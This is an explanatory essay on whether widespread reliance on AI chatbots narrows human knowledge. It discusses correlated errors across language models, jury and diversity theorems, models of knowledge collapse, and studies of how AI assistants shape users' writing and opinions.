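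Recent results in mathematics also give reason to doubt that researchers would make fewer discoveries if people studied a narrower range of topics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof settled two other central conjectures. The next month, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. If AI can solve problems that people failed to solve for years, a field could progress faster even while its human researchers worked on fewer topics.

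But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Software checked both proofs, so nobody had to judge them from a few noisy trials, as laboratories do in Zollman's model. Human mathematicians had also posed the problems and recognised their importance long before AI solved them. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can answer hard questions people have already posed, but they don't address Messeri and Crockett's main worry, which is that people will stop asking some questions.

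Concentration can also be useful. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may help scientists check and extend each other's results and reach practical solutions to core problems sooner. Suppose each team working on a problem has an independent 20% chance of solving it within a year. One team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 67% with five teams and 89% with ten. An eleventh team would add only about two percentage points, so it would do more good on an equally important neglected problem where it had a 5% chance of success. And if all ten teams got their approach from the same chatbot, their chances wouldn't be independent, and together they might do little better than one team.

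## Error correction: shared mistakes and lost dissent

People can usually catch one another's mistakes, but if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, there may be nobody left to object. Groups therefore correct errors best when their members err independently, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If a chatbot gives many people the same wrong answer, their mistakes are no longer independent, even if each person is right more often than before.

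### Averages and majorities

The social scientist Scott Page calls one version of this point the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose several people estimate a number whose true value is θ. Person i's estimate is sᵢ, and the average of all the estimates is c. Then:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

In words, the squared error of the group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. Suppose three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100:

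| | Guesses | Group average | Average individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80, 95, 140 | 105 | 675 | 650 | 25 |
| Using one assistant | 88, 90, 92 | 90 | 103 | 3 | 100 |

The assistant cuts the average individual squared error by 85%. But the group's squared error quadruples, because everyone now guesses too low and the errors no longer cancel out.

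The theorem is true of any set of numbers, so it can't show that disagreement is good in itself. A fourth person who guessed 1,000 would add a lot of spread but even more individual error. If everyone correctly guessed 100, there would be no spread and no error.

For votes, the equivalent is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that some of them adopt the answer of a single assistant, which is right 70% of the time:

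| People who follow the assistant | Average individual accuracy | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 62% | 80% |
| 41 | 64% | 70% |

When 41 people follow the assistant, its answer effectively decides the vote. If it is right, only ten of the other 60 people need to be right for a correct majority of 51. If it is wrong, 51 of those 60 need to be right, which almost never happens.

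The harm comes from everyone relying on the same source. If each of the 41 people had a different adviser, also right 70% of the time but with independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. A more accurate assistant would do less harm, and if it were right 99% of the time, the group would do slightly better by following it. The 98% baseline is too high for real groups, because people who read the same newspapers and went to the same schools already share many mistakes.

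### Whether different chatbots make different mistakes

Using a range of chatbots would solve the problem if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

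Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. They also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after accounting for company and design. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to catch by asking a second model.

Comparing models with chance makes the overlap look worse than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people instead. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, the human range comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because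 when nobody can predict an event and every forecaster sensibly gives it a 50% chance, they all make the same error.

A simple formula shows what such correlations cost. If n estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.69. With a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range for human forecasters, thirty estimates would be worth 4.4. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows mathematically that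 shared errors can also leave majority votes with an error rate that extra voters can't reduce.

Polling several models can be less accurate than asking one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Weak models in the pool probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include the right answer about as often.

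Newer models still share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) adds that average correlations understate how often every model fails at once. In one test, all 15 leading models were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions, far more than their pairwise correlations implied. These cases matter most for a society because switching to another of the 15 wouldn't help anyone notice the mistake.

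Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups of models with equally capable but less varied ones. The more varied groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the difference was often less than one per 100 questions.

### From shared answers to shared opinions

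Correlated errors between models affect people only if people adopt what the models write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether they do in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a GPT-3 writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards.

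This is more worrying than what Padmakumar and He found, because in their experiment the points writers contributed themselves stayed varied. But Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant and measured opinions straight after the task. A chatbot that sets out both sides might shift opinions much less. The experiment also shows only that one assistant can move many people in the same direction, not that it moves them towards a mistake, since there is no agreed answer on whether social media is good for society.

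The same gap affects nearly all the research on idea diversity. When nine people design the same toy or a thousand short stories are similar, nobody has made a factual error, so these studies don't show how often society is wrong or how long it takes to find out. To measure that, researchers would have to give many groups questions with known answers, provide some of the groups with a shared assistant, and record how quickly each group corrects its mistakes.

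### Homogenized thought

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) nevertheless argue that society is at risk. Their essay in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, covers language, perspective and reasoning. In all three, they argue, models learn the most common patterns and training reinforces them. People then pick up those patterns, and their writing becomes training data for later models.

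The evidence on language includes Sourati's earlier study of texts rewritten by LLMs. The essay adds that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may show early signs in their writing, such as dropped words and repetition, which a chatbot could remove when it tidies up their emails.

On perspective, the essay cites research that gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closer to those of people in rich Western democracies. On reasoning, the essay cites a task in which GPT-4o learned to classify vehicles by a rule with a few exceptions. Telling the model to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn the correct labels, because it generalized too much from the rule.

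These last two results are about models, and don't show that people who use them come to share values or ways of reasoning. The essay's evidence about people comes mainly from short experiments, such as Jakesch's and those on brainstorming. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question, so the essay is better read as a warning than as a finding.

They also write that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able people. This goes further than their source, a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem-solvers looking for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11, and moved forward whenever a step led to a higher number. When one solver got stuck, the next continued from the same place. Ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.5 out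 of 100 on average, while the ten who did best alone reached 92.6. The best solvers used similar steps, so they got stuck in similar places.

A population that relies on one excellent assistant could have the same weakness as the ten best solvers. But the result is disputed. Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that its assumptions almost guarantee its conclusion. Those assumptions imply that a large random group will include someone who can get past any dead end, while the group of top performers amounts to copies of one solver who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also argued that the random group in the simulation benefits from randomness, not from what people would normally call diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result.

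The type of problem may matter more. A solver who does well on one ring of random numbers has little expertise that carries over to another. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the best performers can beat a random group when neighbouring numbers are related, so that a good solution is a clue to where better ones are. Most real problems have some structure of this kind. Few people would want random strangers to design a bridge, but an engineering firm might still benefit from hiring engineers who trained in different places.

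### Models of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how a society could lose unusual knowledge even if everyone acts sensibly. The truth is represented as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people can choose not to learn, pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, or use AI to get a cheaper sample from only the middle, which by default covers a little over half of the distribution. Public knowledge is estimated from the latest 100 samples, and people earn more when their sample moves that estimate closer to the truth. They adjust their choices according to what paid off before.

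The loss builds up because every ten rounds a new generation takes existing public knowledge as the whole truth and samples from that. After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper.

The model also shows what would prevent a collapse. Without new generations, people lose some rare knowledge, but the loss doesn't keep growing. When people learn faster that rare knowledge has become valuable, more of them seek it out. If the AI samples leave out only the most extreme knowledge, the effect is very small. Peterson assumes that AI narrows what people see, so the model isn't evidence that real chatbots do.

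In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the danger comes from people making less effort to learn. Good decisions in the model require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. To invest well, for example, people need to know how shares and bonds work and when they will need the money. They learn both through the same effort, and a little of the general knowledge they gain reaches their community. An AI agent that recommends a portfolio makes this effort less worthwhile. Each user makes better decisions at first, but the community gains less new knowledge. People then have less general knowledge to build on, which makes learning less worthwhile still, so they make even less effort.

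If people cut back sharply on effort and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Society is then best off with advice of intermediate accuracy, but better ways of pooling what people learn always help. If AI can generate new knowledge itself, some general knowledge survives.

Critics question how realistic this model is. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) disputes its basic assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and notes that nobody has measured how much people would reduce their effort. The conjectures that AI proved in autumn 2026 support the first objection, since a proof is general knowledge that anyone can use. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (Robbins) points out that the people in the model are identical and their generations never overlap, so older people can't pass on what they know to younger ones.

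People may also notice when AI gives them a bad answer. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, in which a society gains nothing in the long run from easy copying because too few people keep learning for themselves. In their model, the paradox disappears if people who copy a bad answer from AI then learn the right one themselves. To do that, they must recognise that the answer is bad, which is easier with broken code than with a wrong historical date.

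Some evidence supports the first step in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Kallel cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. But if chatbots now answer the routine questions, the loss of new knowledge could be much smaller than 25%.

Using several different models might slow a collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed amount of text between one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model, then retrained them ten times on their combined output. Four models did best over all ten rounds, although a single model did best over the first few. These models were thousands of times smaller than current chatbots, and the main experiment added no new human text after the first round. Adding some human text each round reduced the damage, but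 having more models still helped.

### What chatbots leave out

In October 2026, TechRadar published Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, with a headline warning of a "vicious cycle" and global knowledge collapse. Such reports are based on Wright, Masud and colleagues' *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures how varied chatbots' claims are. It doesn't model a collapse or study people.

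The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models. They used an LLM to split the answers into 70 million claims, then grouped those with the same meaning. The diversity score for a topic is:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Ten groups of equal size give a score of 10. If one group has 91% of the claims and the other nine have 1% each, the score is 1.6.

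Every model scored below a Google search baseline that used up to 40 web pages per topic. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 compared with 3,110 for the search results. Google's score was 18.7% higher, but the University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied. The correct figure is about 16%. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum because of how they adjusted for sample size. But few people read 40 pages about a topic. Someone who opens only the first search result may well learn less than someone who asks a chatbot, and if everyone opens the same result, they also share its errors.

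The headlines also left out that newer models mostly made more varied claims than older ones, which is evidence against a steady decline in variety, at least up to GPT-5. Models also gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages. However, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and for five of eight countries, answers matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language. None of these scores measures accuracy, so a model could raise its score by making varied false claims.

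### Agreement, resistance and unfamiliar views

Less variety can be a sign that people have learned something. Doctors agree far more about what causes cholera than they did in 1850, and that is an improvement. Shared standards also make it easier to work together, and Sourati and colleagues accept that diversity can make communication and coordination harder. In the jury example, a society needs to know whether the assistant is more reliable than the group's own majority, and the answer will differ from one question to the next.

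AI can help correct a shared mistake as well as spread one. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People whose friends all believe the same theory may rarely hear detailed evidence against it. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' chains, AI ideas also added variety to groups whose members had been copying each other.

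Ghafouri (2025) goes further in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that if AI puts every field's knowledge into the same plain form, each field becomes more uniform, but outsiders can understand its knowledge and combine it with their own. A biologist could borrow a method from economics without first learning the jargon. The paper doesn't test this theory, although it fits the finding that scientists have begun to publish in more fields. Ghafouri expects the benefit only if people question and rework what AI gives them.

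Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that culture resists uniformity. The decline of the best-known chatbot words partly supports this, but people can resist only the uniformity they notice. They notice an overused word more easily than a false claim that everyone has heard from a chatbot, because the claim looks like common knowledge.

How much people defer to an assistant may therefore matter more than how many use it. Suppose the 41 followers in the jury example adopted the assistant's answer only half the time, each deciding separately, and otherwise relied on their own judgement. The majority would then be right about 80% of the time instead of 70%, although each follower would be right slightly less often.
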